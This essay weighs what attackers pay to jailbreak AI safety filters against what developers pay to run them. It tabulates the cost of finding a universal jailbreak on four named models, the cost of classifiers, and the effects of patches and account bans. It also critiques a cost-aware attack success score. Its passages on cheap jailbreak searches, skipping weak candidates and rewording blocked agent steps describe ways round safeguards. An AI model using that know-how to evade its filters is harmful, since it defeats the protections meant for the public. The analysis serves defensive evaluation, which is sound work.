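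A filter on a closed model therefore protects only the abilities that substitutes lack. Attackers who can do what they want with an open-weight model have no reason to attack the filter. It delays the rest until open-weight models catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Its method differs from AISI's, so this estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened. AISI also warns that its figures don't predict when open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that closed models made in April. The hacking results are a poor guide to biology, where developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data.

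### What the attacker pays

If each attempt to get past a filter costs c and has the same chance p of succeeding, one success costs c/p on average. At 2 cents per attempt and a 0.5% success rate, that is $4. A filter that lets through a tenth as many attempts raises the average to $40, which is still less than many textbooks cost.

Finding a universal jailbreak costs a fixed sum F, and each attempt to use it then costs a small amount c. If a share q of attempts succeed, k answers cost F + kc/q. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated F for four leading models in July 2026. They assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and looked for any that worked on at least 75% of requests in one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

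| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200, if one exists |

Timm and colleagues estimate the attacker's cost by multiplying the price of an attempt by the number of candidate jailbreaks tried and the number of attempts each candidate needs. Skilled attackers need to try fewer candidates. Of the 500 combinations an experienced tester chose, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. An attacker can also save money by discarding weak candidates after a few attempts, which cut the estimate for Gemini's chemistry safeguards from $3,300 to $307.

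The estimates cover only what the developer charges for queries. They assume the attacker already has the researchers' tools, and they leave out wages and banned accounts. They also exclude attacks that adapt to the model's answers, so $14,200 is not a minimum for a skilled team. The tests also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but AISI's specialists had found one for hacking requests in about six hours, before OpenAI changed its safeguards. The contrast between $58 and $14,200 is more reliable than either figure. An attacker who can use any of the four models will therefore start with the weakest, however much developers spend on defending the others.

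If each attempt costs 2 cents, p is 0.5% and q is 75%, a $278 search becomes cheaper than retrying after 70 answers, and a $14,200 search after about 3,600. These examples mix figures from different models, so only the pattern is meaningful.

### What the defender pays

The attacker pays for each attempt, while the developer has to pay for checking every customer's requests. Consider a hypothetical service that handles a billion requests a month at a computing cost of 2 cents each. The service loses 10 cents of business for each harmless request it blocks, and it spends $600,000 a month on staff to maintain the filter. The next table applies Anthropic's measured rates for computing and false positives to this service.

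| Monthly cost | 2025 classifiers (23.7% more computing, 0.38% of harmless requests blocked) | 2026 system with probe (about 1%, 0.05%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $4.74 million | $200,000 |
| Blocked harmless requests | $380,000 | $50,000 |
| Staff | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Total | $5.72 million | $850,000 |

Even $850,000 is far more than the $4 an attacker pays for an answer, but it comes to less than a tenth of a cent per request, and the same filter works against every attacker. Engineering can also lower the bill, as the two columns show. Staff may then become the largest expense, because people have to find new jailbreaks, retrain classifiers and review flagged accounts. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards, and it later announced a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock.

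When a filter blocks a legitimate repair, the customer may lose an hour, and that loss never appears in the developer's accounts. For rare harms, these customers far outnumber the attackers, so a developer that counts only its own expenses will tend to make the filter too strict or put it in the wrong place.

Web censors face the same imbalance. A college in Yiwu agreed to pay 170,000 yuan (about $24,000) for a system that traces foreign browsing to individual accounts, according to China Digital Times. That would buy a year's airport subscription for about 700 students. But the college doesn't need to outspend students if fear of a disciplinary record stops most of them from subscribing. Such systems also produce false positives. One student in Zhejiang who was applying for a visa reported having to explain visits to foreign immigration websites, made without any circumvention tool.

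### When the advantage reverses

A fast patch can make an expensive search for a jailbreak worthless, because the attacker has to recover the fixed cost of the search from the answers they get before the patch. The next table divides that cost among those answers, again assuming that each attempt costs 2 cents and the jailbreak works 75% of the time.

| Answers before the patch | Cost per answer, $278 search | Cost per answer, $14,200 search |
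|---|---|---|
| 10 | $27.83 | $1,420 |
| 100 | $2.81 | $142 |
| 1,000 | $0.30 | $14.23 |
| 10,000 | $0.05 | $1.45 |

The lottery costs $4 an answer, so the expensive search pays off only if the jailbreak keeps working for thousands of answers. The developer also pays only once for a patch, while everyone who was using that jailbreak bears the loss. Patching is much less effective against cheap searches, because an attacker who can find a replacement for $278 may hardly notice the patch.

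When accounts are expensive, replacing banned ones adds more to the cost of repeated attempts than the queries do. If each attempt carries a 5% chance of a ban and each account costs $20, the answer that costs $4 in queries also costs $220 in accounts.

The defender also has an advantage when a harm requires many successes, but the size of that advantage depends on whether the attacker can check each one. If ten steps each need an answer and the attacker can test every answer before going on, all ten cost $40, ten times as much as one. If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being correct, a novice who can't check them has only a 35% chance of getting all ten right.

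Long AI tasks resemble video calls through the Great Firewall, which need many connections in a row. Suppose an AI agent needs 100 requests to carry out an attack, and the filter has a 5% chance of blocking each one. If one block ends the task, the agent finishes 0.6% of the time. If the attacker can reword the blocked request and continue from the same point, each block only forces another attempt. A developer can therefore stop many more attacks by suspending the whole task than by refusing one step.

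### A success rate that counts the cost

Ordinary success rates give the same credit to an attack that works on the first call to the model and one that works on the 250th. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a discount for the extra calls. A failed attack scores 0 and a successful one scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)²,

where K is the number of calls after the first and N is the most extra calls that the test allows. A success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through scores 0.95 and one at the very end scores 0.8. The average over all requests is the cost-aware success rate. Menon and Cheng justify the discount by pointing out that each call gives the developer another chance to detect the attack. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* addresses the same problem differently: this 2026 comparison allows competing attacks an equal number of queries, as a stand-in for their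 price and the risk of detection.

Menon and Cheng tested their score on three small open-weight models. For the automated jailbreak PAIR, the discount lowered the success rate from 17% to 13.6%, from 31% to 24.8% and from 60% to 48%. Each new figure is exactly 80% of the old one, so every success received the maximum discount. They explain that PAIR always used its full budget of 20 rounds, so the discounted figures do not measure how soon it succeeded.

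The discount is also a poor fit for an attacker whose attempts are nearly free, because it depends on the share of the budget used, not on what the calls cost. The next table adds a price of 2 cents a call. It also adds the chance that an attacker would get that far if each failed call carried a 5% risk of a ban.

| When the attack succeeds | Cost-aware score | Price of the calls | Chance of no ban by then |
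|---|---|---|---|
| 1st call | 1.00 | $0.02 | 100% |
| 20th of 20 allowed | 0.80 | $0.40 | 38% |
| 20th of 10,000 allowed | Almost 1.00 | $0.40 | 38% |
| 10,000th of 10,000 allowed | 0.80 | $200 | Practically zero |

The two attacks that succeed on the 20th call cost the same and carry the same risk, but the score penalises only the one with the smaller call budget. A tester could almost eliminate the penalty by allowing more calls. An attacker who pays 2 cents a call and faces no bans would hardly care about 19 extra calls, so a 20% penalty makes the attack look less dangerous than it is. The success rate after a stated number of attempts, reported with the price in dollars, is more useful for assessing that kind of attack.

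If bans are likely, the discount is far too small, since it can lower the score by at most 20%. Its quadratic shape has some justification, because if a monitor raises the risk of a ban in proportion to the number of earlier failures, the chance of having been caught initially grows with the square of K. A better score would keep that shape but use the actual number of calls instead of the share of the budget, and base the size of the discount on measured detection rates. Menon and Cheng did not test any detection system, and they recommend reporting their score alongside the ordinary success rate.
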